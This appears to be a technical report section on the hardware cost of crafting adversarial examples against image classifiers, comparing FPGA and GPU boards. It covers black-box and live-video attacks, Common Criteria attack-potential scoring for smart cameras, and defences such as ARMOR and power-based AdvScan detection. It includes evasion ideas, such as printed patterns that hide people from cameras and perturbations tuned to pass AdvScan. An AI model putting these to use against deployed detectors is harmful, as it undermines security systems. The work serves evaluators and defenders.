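C is what the attacker pays others for computation, such as cloud rental or per-query fees. E is the cost of electricity, H is a share of the hardware's price, and T is the transfer rate. If an example costs 2 cents to make and one in five fools the target, each success costs 10 cents on average. Searches that fail on the surrogate also use time and electricity, so the attacker has to include them in C, E and H.

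The transfer rate T divides every other term, so raising it from 20% to 40% halves the whole cost, while a board that used no electricity would only remove E. An accelerator can also make attacks more expensive: if its rounded surrogate halves the transfer rate, it has to produce examples at half the price to break even.

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021), a game-theoretic analysis of attackers and defenders, separates an attacker's initial costs from the ongoing ones. The ongoing costs are mainly the computation of perturbations, plus any fee per prediction. The initial costs include hardware and the work of researching the victim, collecting data, training a surrogate and acquiring the necessary skill. An attacker incurs some of these even if they never attack. Hardware is the only initial cost in the formula above, so the formula's result is too low for someone who plans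 a handful of attacks but fairly accurate for one who plans a million.

Researchers more often measure an attack by the number of queries it makes than by its price. *Risk Under Pressure*, a paper on attacks against language models, argues that a fixed query budget ignores differences in computation between attacks, which can be orders of magnitude. It proposes counting the total number of arithmetic operations instead. This measures effort better, but it isn't enough to decide which hardware to buy, because the same operation costs different amounts on different chips.

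### Three comparisons of ordinary inference

There are no measurements of an FPGA generating adversarial examples, so the best available guide is how fast small boards run forward passes. In *FPGA-Based Hardware Accelerators for Deep Learning in Mobile Robotics*, Al-Ameri (2023) tested two boards that helped a robot decide whether its path was blocked. AMD's Kria KV260 is an FPGA board, which ran a single B4096 DPU core, and NVIDIA's Jetson Nano is a small computer with a GPU. The KV260 was up to 9.5 times faster, but the Nano was 1.6 times faster on AlexNet.

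AlexNet's weights are the likely reason. In one run the FPGA moved 54.5 megabytes to or from external memory for AlexNet, compared with 10.2 for GoogLeNet and 11.6 for ResNet-18. Part of AlexNet's computation also ran on the board's ordinary processor instead of the DPU. An attacker who chose the KV260 for its speed on GoogLeNet could lose all of that advantage by changing surrogates.

The comparison also makes the FPGA look better than it should. Al-Ameri ran 8-bit models on the KV260 and unrounded 32-bit models on the Nano, and the 8-bit versions were 3 to 5 percentage points less accurate. The boards drew similar power, 8.0 to 9.4 watts for the KV260 and 7.6 to 8.2 for the Nano, so any energy saving came from finishing sooner. The Nano is an old product. NVIDIA announced the end of the 4-gigabyte kit in *Jetson Nano Developer Kit EOL* and recommended its newer Orin series for new designs.

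The speed test doesn't measure one of the Nano's advantages for an attacker, which is that it can calculate input gradients. Al-Ameri ran the Nano's models in PyTorch, which supports this, whereas the FPGA's DPU only runs the forward pass. If a search without gradients takes ten times as many operations as PGD, the FPGA is no longer faster.

Calì, Falaschetti and Biagetti (2025), in *Optimized Implementation of YOLOv3-Tiny for Real-Time Image and Video Recognition on FPGA*, used a much cheaper board that cost about €150. They took YOLOv3-Tiny, a small network that finds objects in pictures, removed parts of it and stored most of the rest in 4-bit numbers. They then used FINN to turn it into a circuit for a Zynq-7020 chip. The board processed 208 images per second and the whole board drew 2.55 watts, measured at the supply.

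The speed is for batches of 100 random inputs, which keep every stage of the pipeline busy. When images were processed one at a time, each took 6.07 milliseconds, or 165 per second. FINN's standard driver, the software that passes images to the circuit, raised this to about 12 milliseconds, and a live camera connected by network cable reached 30 frames per second. The board drew 1.9 watts, most of the total power, before Calì and colleagues loaded the circuit. Halving the circuit's energy use would therefore save only about an eighth of the total.

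The smaller network was also much less accurate at detecting objects. On a standard object-detection score, it got 17.7% for cars in drone photographs, against 41.8% for the original YOLOv3-Tiny. Calì and colleagues expected a drop because they had removed one of the two branches that detect objects of different sizes. The network did better on their own drone footage. But a surrogate this inaccurate may be a poor guide to what will fool a full-sized detector.

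In the same study, Google's Coral Edge TPU, a fixed inference-only accelerator, processed 149 images per second, one at a time. Judging by its datasheet, it draws up to 2.4 watts. That is about the same energy per image as the FPGA, although a datasheet figure for one device isn't directly comparable to a measurement of a complete board. An attacker who only needs low-energy forward passes may not need an FPGA.

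*Acceleration and Energy Optimization of Convolutional Neural Networks on Zynq-7000 SoC* (Slimani and Boudjit, 2026) reports the most lopsided comparison, with about 470 images per second per watt for an FPGA and 0.01 for a GTX 1060 graphics card. This ratio of 47,000 to one is almost useless for comparing the chips because they ran very different networks. The FPGA ran LeNet, which recognizes digits in small images, while the graphics card ran Mask R-CNN, which finds and outlines objects in photographs.

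Slimani and Boudjit's power figures are doubtful too. They used design software to estimate 0.57 watts for LeNet, but Calì and colleagues' board, which has the same chip, drew over three times as much while idle. The estimate therefore can't represent what a complete board takes from a battery. Slimani and Boudjit's speed comparison is sounder because it was made within one chip. Using the FPGA's logic instead of its ordinary processor cut the time for 600 CIFAR-10 images from 191 seconds to 4, a speedup of about 48 times. But even LeNet filled all the block RAM, so there would be little room for a larger surrogate or for the stored values that a backward pass needs.

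### The electricity bill

At 208 forward passes per second and 2.55 watts, a search with 1,000 passes takes 4.8 seconds and uses about 12 joules. If electricity costs €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, that search costs about a millionth of a euro. The attacker could repeat it a million times for €1, though this would take 55 days. If each trial depends on the last, as in Square Attack, the single-image speed applies, and each search takes 6.1 seconds and uses 15 joules.

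These figures combine a measured inference speed with an assumed number of passes, because Calì and colleagues didn't run an attack. Electricity would be a serious expense only if the figures were wrong by a factor of thousands.

A more efficient chip saves an attacker very little money. On ResNet-50, Omidsajedi and colleagues' FPGA used about 0.37 joules less per image than their graphics cards did in their fastest run, which saves 0.003 cents over a search of 1,000 passes. Saving €150 would take about five million such searches, or about nine months of continuous work on the three-core FPGA.

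The price of the hardware usually matters more. If the attacker makes 100 adversarial examples on a €150 board and then throws it away, H is €1.50 per example. If the board runs continuously for three years, H for a 4.8-second search falls below a thousandth of a cent. Someone who already owns a gaming PC can treat H as close to zero from the start.

The attacker's time is also a cost. Al-Ameri found that deploying a model on the FPGA required no knowledge of circuit design but was more involved than using the GPU. If an attacker values their time at €20 an hour, a 40-hour week spent getting the FPGA to work costs €800, more than five times the price of Calì and colleagues' board.

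Renting avoids most of this. In Omidsajedi and colleagues' fastest run, each RTX A6000 card classified about 470 images per second. If an attacker could rent one for €1 an hour (an assumed price), €150 would pay for roughly 250 million ResNet-50 passes, or 250,000 searches. The card could also calculate gradients, so many of those searches could be much shorter. *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Underutilized GPU* presents a training method that uses GPU hardware left underused during attack generation. The rented card may have similar spare capacity, which an attacker with many images could try to use by running larger batches.

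### What small GPU boards cost

An attacker who needs low power but also wants gradients can buy a newer Jetson. These boards have become much more expensive. In July 2026, Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* listed these changes, among others:

| Jetson product | Memory | Previous price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano module | 4 GB | $199 | $349 |
| Orin Nano Super developer kit | 8 GB | $249 | $399 |
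| Orin NX module | 16 GB | $599 | $999 |
| AGX Orin module | 64 GB | $1,599 | $2,999 |

The most expensive kit on the list, the AGX Thor, went from $3,499 to $5,499. The module prices are for bulk orders, and a module needs a carrier board to work. The Orin Nano Super kit includes one, along with an 8-gigabyte module, according to SparkFun's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin™ Nano Super Developer Kit*. NVIDIA rates the kit at up to 67 trillion operations per second and says it can move 102 gigabytes per second to and from memory.

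At $399, the kit costs more than Calì and colleagues' FPGA board, but it is probably the better purchase for most attackers. It runs ordinary GPU software, and changing the surrogate doesn't require a new circuit. The FPGA board makes more sense for someone who has very little power available and doesn't need to change surrogates.

### When the target is on the other end of a network

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 queries to a website and each answer takes 200 milliseconds, for a total of 200 seconds. If the attacker's own computation takes another 20 seconds, the whole attack lasts 220 seconds. An accelerator that does the local work ten times faster reduces this to 202 seconds, a saving of 8%, and even an infinitely fast one would save only 9%.

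Fees make the imbalance larger. If the provider charged a tenth of a cent per query, 1,000 queries would cost €1, about a million times as much as the electricity for 1,000 forward passes on Calì and colleagues' board. The provider may also cap the number of queries. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, put practical limits at a few hundred to a few thousand. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* points out that a failed attack can also give the defender information that makes the next one easier to detect.

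Swaminathan and Akgün's Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA) saves time by sending fewer queries to the target model, which returns only a label. In one example, the attacker wants a picture that resembles a spoonbill but that the model labels a bee-eater, another kind of bird. TEA starts with a real photograph of a bee-eater and gradually blends in the spoonbill, checking that the model still labels the picture a bee-eater.

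The blending leaves the outlines of the bee-eater mostly alone, because classifiers rely heavily on edges. An edge detector first gives every pixel a value M, close to 1 on an edge and 0 in a smooth area. The attack then changes the current image x towards the spoonbill image s:

x′ = x + α(s − x)(1 − M)

Suppose α is 0.1, and a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the bee-eater picture and 100 in the spoonbill picture. Its brightness falls to 190 in a smooth area but stays at 200 on a strong edge, where M is 1. When blending the whole image stops working, TEA continues with small patches, and an older attack can take over for the final refinements.

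Swaminathan and Akgün tested this on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures and four classifiers. TEA needed 251 queries on average to remove 60% of the distance between the two pictures, while the next fastest method needed 845. At 200 milliseconds per query, that is 50 seconds instead of 169, which saves far more time than the accelerator did in the earlier example. TEA has no surrogate to run and does little more than detect edges and blend images, so an FPGA would have almost nothing to accelerate.

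But the perturbations are still large at this stage. After 400 queries to ResNet-50, half the altered pictures were at least 48.8 units from the source picture. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's definitions, this is a typical change of about 32 brightness levels per value. Making the change hard to see would take more queries.

If an attacker uses only a surrogate and never queries the target, all the work is local computation, so a tenfold speedup makes the whole job ten times shorter. But cutting it from 20 seconds to 2 matters little if there is no deadline.

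### Live video

Speed matters when the attacker has a deadline. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces a new frame every 33 milliseconds. Ten PGD steps take twenty passes through the network, ten forward and ten backward, so an attacker who wanted a fresh perturbation for each frame would have about 1.7 milliseconds per pass, and less after allowing time to read the camera and deliver the result.

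None of the FPGA systems above comes close. Calì and colleagues' board could fit five forward passes of its small detector into one frame, and one DPU core in Omidsajedi and colleagues' test could fit only two complete passes of ResNet-50. PGD steps have to run in order, so the relevant figure is the 6.07-millisecond delay for a single image, not the batch rate of 208 images per second.

Consecutive frames usually look alike, so the attacker could start each search from the previous frame's perturbation and take only two steps. That would allow about 8 milliseconds per pass. A board like Calì and colleagues' might just meet that deadline if someone added a backward pass as fast as the forward one. With FINN's standard driver, which takes 12 milliseconds per image, the same board would miss it. A twofold speedup could therefore decide whether the attack works, although nobody in these studies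 has tried it.

With a universal perturbation, the attacker only has to add a stored pattern to each frame. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that takes 150,528 additions per frame, or about 4.5 million per second at 30 frames per second, which is a tiny load even for a slow processor.

Most published studies of camera interception don't use a live search. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, generate a universal perturbation and add it to images as they travel from a camera to a detector. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes sending a driver-assistance system false frames prepared in advance. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) describes a more selective attack, intended to make a classifier miss one kind of action while still recognising the others.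 It assumes that the attacker knows the model and can already alter the video stream.

Cruder tampering also needs little computing power. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) considers adding noise or blur to the camera images, or replacing them. These attacks typically added little computation, and the frame rate stayed near normal. *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) describes replacing live surveillance footage with a recording that the attacker adjusts as the light changes. It argues that a network of compromised devices could have enough computing power to do this without a separate server.

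All of these attackers can access the connection between the camera and the model, which is more access than the threat model's ordinary input gives. Getting that access is the difficult part, and a faster chip doesn't help with it. An attacker outside the system has a stronger reason to compute the perturbation live, because the viewing angle and lighting keep changing. But displaying the perturbation and waiting for the camera to capture it take up some of the same 33 milliseconds.

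### Models that do not fit

Large language models, and vision-language models that accept pictures as well as text, can be too big for a low-power device's memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 7 at 8 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits. The Orin Nano Super kit has 8 gigabytes, which must also hold the operating system and the intermediate results, so the 16-bit version doesn't fit and the 8-bit version leaves very little space. Some ordinary vision networks also need a lot of memory, such as Mask R-CNN, which took up about 5.5 gigabytes on the graphics card in Slimani and Boudjit's test.

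The 4-bit version takes up 3.5 gigabytes, nearly 900 times the size of the ZCU102's block RAM, so an FPGA would have to read the weights from external memory for every pass. The Jetson reads memory at 102 gigabytes per second, so a forward pass takes at least 34 milliseconds. Each PGD step also needs a backward pass, which reads the weights again, so ten steps would take at least 0.7 seconds, or about 20 frames of video.

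The arithmetic could take even longer. These models divide their input into small pieces called tokens, and each token takes roughly two operations per parameter. One forward pass on a 500-token input would need about 7 trillion operations, which would take a tenth of a second at the Jetson's maximum advertised speed. Real programs rarely reach that speed.

The attacker could choose a smaller surrogate, at the risk of a lower transfer rate, or buy more memory. A 64-gigabyte AGX Orin module could hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes 35 gigabytes. But the module costs $2,999 even in bulk, and an attacker who needed a model that size for only a few evenings would almost certainly spend less by renting a large GPU.

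## What edge and IoT security assessments should change

Security evaluators also add up what an attack would require, but in points instead of euros. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products, publishes a scoring method that several other schemes have adapted. A low score counts against the product because it means that even a weak attacker could carry out the attack. A cheap accelerator affects the product's rating only if it changes the attack's score.

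### How evaluators score an attack

Attack potential is a score for the effort an attack takes. In Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), it is the sum of the points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
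| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out, so the attacker's computing time is only part of it. The window of opportunity is the access to the product that the attack requires. It counts as easy if the attacker needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product, and as difficult if they need at least a month of access or at least a hundred copies. Equipment counts as specialised if it isn't readily available to the attacker but they can get it without undue effort.

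A total of 9 or less is rated Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, and 20 to 24 is High. Evaluators test a product at one of five levels, VAN.1 to VAN.5. A successful Basic attack makes the product fail at every level, while a successful Enhanced-Basic attack makes it fail only at VAN.3 and above. In Common Criteria's example, a product that claims VAN.5 fails because of an attack worth 21 points.

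The numbers are less exact than they look. The manual states that no mathematical proof supports them, and it allows evaluators to choose values between them.

An attack also has to break one of the product's stated security requirements. If a camera's maker promises only encrypted video and protected passwords, a printed pattern that hides a person from the camera breaks neither promise, so the evaluator has nothing to score. Evaluators should therefore begin an assessment of a smart camera by stating what it must still recognise when someone tries to fool it, and how large a change it must withstand.

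### Scoring an attack on a smart camera

Suppose a thief wants to get past a shop camera's person detector by carrying a printed pattern. The pattern has to work from many angles and in different light, so they test 11,000 candidates on a surrogate model, each in 1,000 views, which takes 11 million forward passes. Based on Slimani and Boudjit's timings for a small image classifier on a Zynq chip, this search would take about 40 days on the chip's ordinary processor and about 20 hours on its FPGA logic. A real person detector would probably be slower on both. The thief spends another ten days choosing a surrogate, printing patterns and trying them on a store-bought camera of the same model.

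| Factor | Ordinary processor | FPGA board |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 50 days: 7 | 11 days: 2 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0, or specialised: 4 |
| Total | 11 | 6 or 10 |
| Rating | Enhanced-Basic | Basic or Enhanced-Basic |

The accelerator cuts the elapsed-time score by five points, and the rating then depends on how the evaluator classifies a €150 board. Common Criteria's examples of specialised equipment are power-analysis tools and hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. A board that anyone can order online seems closer to standard equipment, in which case the attack is Basic and the camera fails at every level. If the thief had to design a custom circuit, the evaluator might rate them as an expert. That would add three points,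 but the total of 9 would still be Basic.

The gap between the two columns grows if patterns often fail to transfer. The manual tells evaluators to consider how an attacker would turn a partial result into a useful attack, and a pattern that fools only the surrogate is a partial result. If the thief needed five searches to find a pattern that worked on the real camera, the ordinary processor would take over 200 days, so elapsed time would score 19 and the attack 23, which is High. The FPGA would take just over four days. Adding the ten days of other work brings the total to slightly more than two weeks, so elapsed time would score 4 and the attack 8 with standard equipment, which is still Basic.

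But an evaluator shouldn't use the slow processor as the baseline. According to the manual, hardware can replace time, and evaluators should consider the less expensive combination for the exploitation phase. A gaming PC is standard equipment and would probably finish the search sooner than the FPGA. In Flengas's training tests, even a laptop graphics card was more than three times as fast as the FPGA. The 11 points came from assuming an attacker with an unusually slow computer. With a gaming PC, the attack scores 6 and is rated Basic even without an FPGA.

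For many attacks, the choice of chip doesn't affect the score. A search of 1,000 forward passes would take about five minutes on the same slow processor, and the table gives no points for anything that takes up to a day.

Speed can matter much more when the window of opportunity is too short for the attack. The table lists this case as "none", meaning that the attack is impossible in practice and gets no score. The manual's example is a secret key that changes every week when the attack needs two weeks. Similarly, an evaluator might rule out an attack that has to adapt to a scene within ten seconds because a portable computer needs a minute. A low-power chip that adapted it in five seconds would make the attack worth considering again. Assessors should therefore recheck the attacks they ruled out for lack of time when hardware improves.

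### After someone publishes the pattern

The thief needs a computer to find the pattern, but anyone can then download it and use it with only a printer. Some schemes score these stages separately. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices*, guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, assigns points for identifying an attack and for exploiting it, then adds them because both stages are part of the complete attack.

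An accelerator affects only the identification stage. For someone who prints a published pattern, the camera attack scores one point, because it requires brief access to the target. Assessors should report this exploitation score separately as well as in the total, especially for a mass-market camera. The score depends on whether the pattern works on many cameras and many people, so the test must measure that too.

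### Vehicles and other schemes

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, assessors rate how feasible an attack is. The scale is reversed, so an attack that takes little effort has high feasibility and one that takes very high effort has very low feasibility. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that one way to rate feasibility is to use the five attack-potential factors from ISO/IEC 18045. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 18045 has the same technical content as the Common Criteria manual, according to Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025).

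Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess how companies apply the vehicle standard, note that it recommends three methods for rating attacks rather than prescribing one. These include attack potential and the exploitability part of CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Two teams could therefore rate the same attack on a car's camera differently. A team that uses attack potential can account for a faster chip under elapsed time, but another method may have no factor that reflects the chip's speed.

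Connected devices have their own schemes. PSA Certified (2024) uses almost the same factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge, access to the product, and equipment. The European method for smartcards also draws on the Common Criteria manual, but GlobalPlatform (2026) points out that its tables and values differ. A score therefore means little without the name and version of the table, because the five points that the accelerator saved in the camera example might be worth more or less under another table.

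### Slow attacks and limited queries

Making attacks slower, for example by choosing a model that takes longer to search, gains a manufacturer fewer points if an attacker can divide the search into independent parts and run them on many PCs. A search that takes five months on one PC is worth 15 points. An attacker who spreads it over 200 PCs could finish in 18 hours. The attack then scores 0 for elapsed time and 4 for specialised equipment, so the total falls by 11 points. The camera search can be divided this way because each pattern needs tests in 1,000 separate views.

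A better algorithm can speed up an attack even more than better hardware can. Square Attack needed far fewer forward passes on Inception-v3 than ZOO, published two years earlier, although the two attacks limited the perturbation differently. An attacker can switch from ZOO to Square Attack without changing chips. An attacker can also do the slow work of computing a universal perturbation once, then reuse it on many inputs.

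Rate limits are different because an attacker's accelerator can't make the target answer faster, but they still have to be strict enough for the attack in question. Common Criteria gives the example of a terminal with a code of at least four digits. Excluding repeated digits and runs such as 3456 leaves 5,026 four-digit codes. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, so a careful attacker makes five every five minutes, or 60 an hour, and finds the code in about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack just one point.

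At the same rate of 60 queries per hour, a black-box attack that took 1,000 queries would last less than 17 hours and add no points for time. But Huckelberry and colleagues used 50,000 queries to train their surrogate models, which would take about 35 days at that rate and add 7 points. If every query had to go to somebody else's system, the attacker would need access for more than a month, which would add another 10 points.

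An attacker could avoid most of this, for a single point, by buying nine copies of the product and dividing the queries between them. They would finish in about four days, with no risk of being noticed. Rate limits are therefore more useful for a website, or for a product that attackers can't easily buy, than for an ordinary consumer device. They don't stop someone who trains a surrogate on public data and never queries the target. A live camera can't limit its queries this way because it has to examine every frame, but its maker can at least leave detailed scores out of its answers.

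### What a test should report

Testers should attack the model that the manufacturer ships, with its final rounding, rather than the full-precision laboratory version. They should also adapt the attack to the rounding. A tester who used only ZOO on Costa and Pinto's 8-bit classifier, for example, would have wrongly reported that it was robust. A reasonable minimum is one attack that uses straight-through gradients and another that needs no gradient, with changes large enough to survive the rounding.

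Wall-clock time alone soon goes out of date. A useful entry might read: "PGD, budget 8 of 255, 20 steps from each of five starting points, 100 forward and 100 backward passes per image, no queries to the target during the search, 12 seconds on the named board." A reader with faster hardware can then estimate their own time. The tester should also state whether they measured the time, simulated it or calculated it from another result.

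Assessments are more useful when they show how the success rate changes with the number of steps. If the rate levels off after 20 steps, a faster chip probably won't improve that attack much. If it is still rising when the test stops, an attacker with more computing power or patience will do better than the tester.

This matters especially in short evaluations. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (iTeh Standards, 2022) describes EN 17640, a European standard in which evaluators plan their work around estimated times for each task. If an evaluator has two days for attacks and an attacker has two months, the evaluator may find no adversarial examples only because time ran out.

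Testers should also try adversarial examples made on surrogate models that an attacker could plausibly obtain, such as a public model for the same task, a version of the target at another precision, or a model trained on the target's outputs. If attackers can extract the weights from a captured device, testers should include an exact copy of the target. The report should give both the share of all images on which the attack fooled the target and the transfer rate, which counts only images on which the attack fooled the surrogate.

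Existing standards allow all of these changes. NIST's taxonomy describes attackers by what they know and what access they have, so an assessor who uses it has to decide separately how much computing power to assume. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and design it accordingly, and an attacker's hardware can be part of that assessment. ETSI, a European standards body, publishes a baseline for consumer IoT devices that covers passwords, updates and the handling of vulnerability reports. These measures make it harder to take over a camera and copy its model. In a separate baseline for AI systems, ETSI asks developers to consider threats and test their systems. A manufacturer can meet these demands without considering what chip an attacker might use, so the assessor has to include that question in the test plan.

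### Defenders can use the same chips

Testers have a practical reason to use low-power hardware, because it may be the only way to test the deployed model at a reasonable speed. Emulating unusual arithmetic in software can take days for each adversarial example, as it did for Guesmi and colleagues, and a tester with the actual chip avoids the emulation. At the 208 images per second of Calì and colleagues' board, a million forward passes would take about 80 minutes, enough to give 1,000 images a search of 1,000 passes each. (This assumes that the searches run in parallel and keep the pipeline full.)

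Defenders can also use an FPGA to run a network hardened against attack. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed such a system to classify objects in radar images, with small satellites as one possible use. They first train the network adversarially, using PGD with a budget of 8 out of 255. Adversarial training tends to require larger networks, so they then remove channels, the outputs of each layer's filters, to reduce the chip's work.

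At each step, they remove the channel with the highest ratio of hardware saving to estimated importance. For instance, a channel that would save 10 units and has an importance of 2 scores 5, while one that would save 6 units and has an importance of 0.5 scores 12, so they remove the second first. After each removal, they attack the network with 20 steps of PGD on a small set of images. They stop removing channels when accuracy under attack has dropped by more than 5% of its starting value, for example from 60% to below 57%. They then do a little more adversarial training, round the weights to 8 bits, and test the network again with PGD.

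On a large FPGA, each layer can have its own stage in a pipeline. On a small one, the layers can run one at a time on the same circuit, which processes their channels in groups. A layer with 40 channels on a circuit built for 16 would need three rounds, with half the circuit idle in the last.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues report networks up to 18.3 times smaller, with 3.1 times fewer multiplications and additions, that kept their robustness. Classification on the FPGA was up to 68.1 times faster than on a CPU and 6.4 times faster than on a GPU. It was also up to 169.7 times more energy efficient than on the CPU and 33.2 times more than on the GPU. These figures are the best cases from two radar datasets and three network designs, and they apply to running the classifier rather than attacking it.

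Testing again after rounding is good practice, but the framework measures robustness only as accuracy against PGD. An attacker can use another method, and PGD can miss adversarial examples that a gradient-free search finds, as it did on the network trained with Clean Logit Pairing. The attacker can also exceed the budget of 8 out of 255, or change the object instead of the pixel values. An assessor should try these options before accepting the network as robust.

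### Detecting attacks from power use

Other defences look for signs of an attack while the model runs. DeepFense (2018) ran checking modules alongside the main network, and HASI adds noise to the network's calculations and examines how its output responds. Attackers who know about such a check can search for examples that also pass it. EMShepherd, another detector for FPGA-based accelerators, trains a classifier on electromagnetic signals from ordinary and adversarial inputs. Paul and Zuzak object that detectors trained on known attacks may miss new ones.

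Their own detector, AdvScan, learns only from ordinary inputs. It runs on microcontrollers, which are much smaller than the FPGAs in the earlier systems, and needs no access to the model's weights. The user puts a 10-ohm resistor in the chip's power supply line and measures the voltage across it while the model runs. Adversarial inputs tend to produce unusual values inside the network, which slightly change the power the chip draws.

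Before deployment, the user records power consumption for a set of ordinary inputs in each class and keeps only a narrow band of frequencies around 26.25 megahertz. One recording becomes the template for its class, and the user calculates how closely the others correlate with it. When a new input arrives, AdvScan compares its recording with the template for the model's predicted class. Suppose ordinary recordings have an average correlation of 0.95 with the template and a standard deviation of 0.01. A recording with a correlation of 0.88 is seven standard deviations below average, so AdvScan would flag it. In the main tests, it raised an alarm when an ordinary input would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of deviating as much as the new one.

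Paul and Zuzak tested this on two physical microcontrollers with small models for recognising spoken keywords, photographs and handwritten digits. Across 318,400 inputs, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. Their percentages imply that roughly 250,000 of the inputs were adversarial and 68,000 were ordinary. Zero false alarms in 68,000 ordinary inputs is a strong result, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about one in 23,000. At that rate, a device that processed one input per second would raise a false alarm about every six hours.

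AdvScan can delay each answer until it has checked the device's power consumption, or raise an alarm afterwards, when the device may already have acted. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, since a hardware fault or an ageing chip could also change the power consumption. The user has to record new templates whenever the model changes substantially, and perhaps periodically as the chip ages.

The three attacks tested (FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's) try to change the model's answer but not to keep its power use normal. An attacker who knew about AdvScan could penalise perturbations that produce unusual values inside the surrogate during the search. If the surrogate resembled the target closely enough, the target might draw nearly normal power when processing the resulting examples. The attacker could also buy the same microcontroller, measure its power use with a resistor and discard every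 example that set off the alarm. The microcontroller's speed would limit this testing, so an FPGA would speed up only the generation of candidates.
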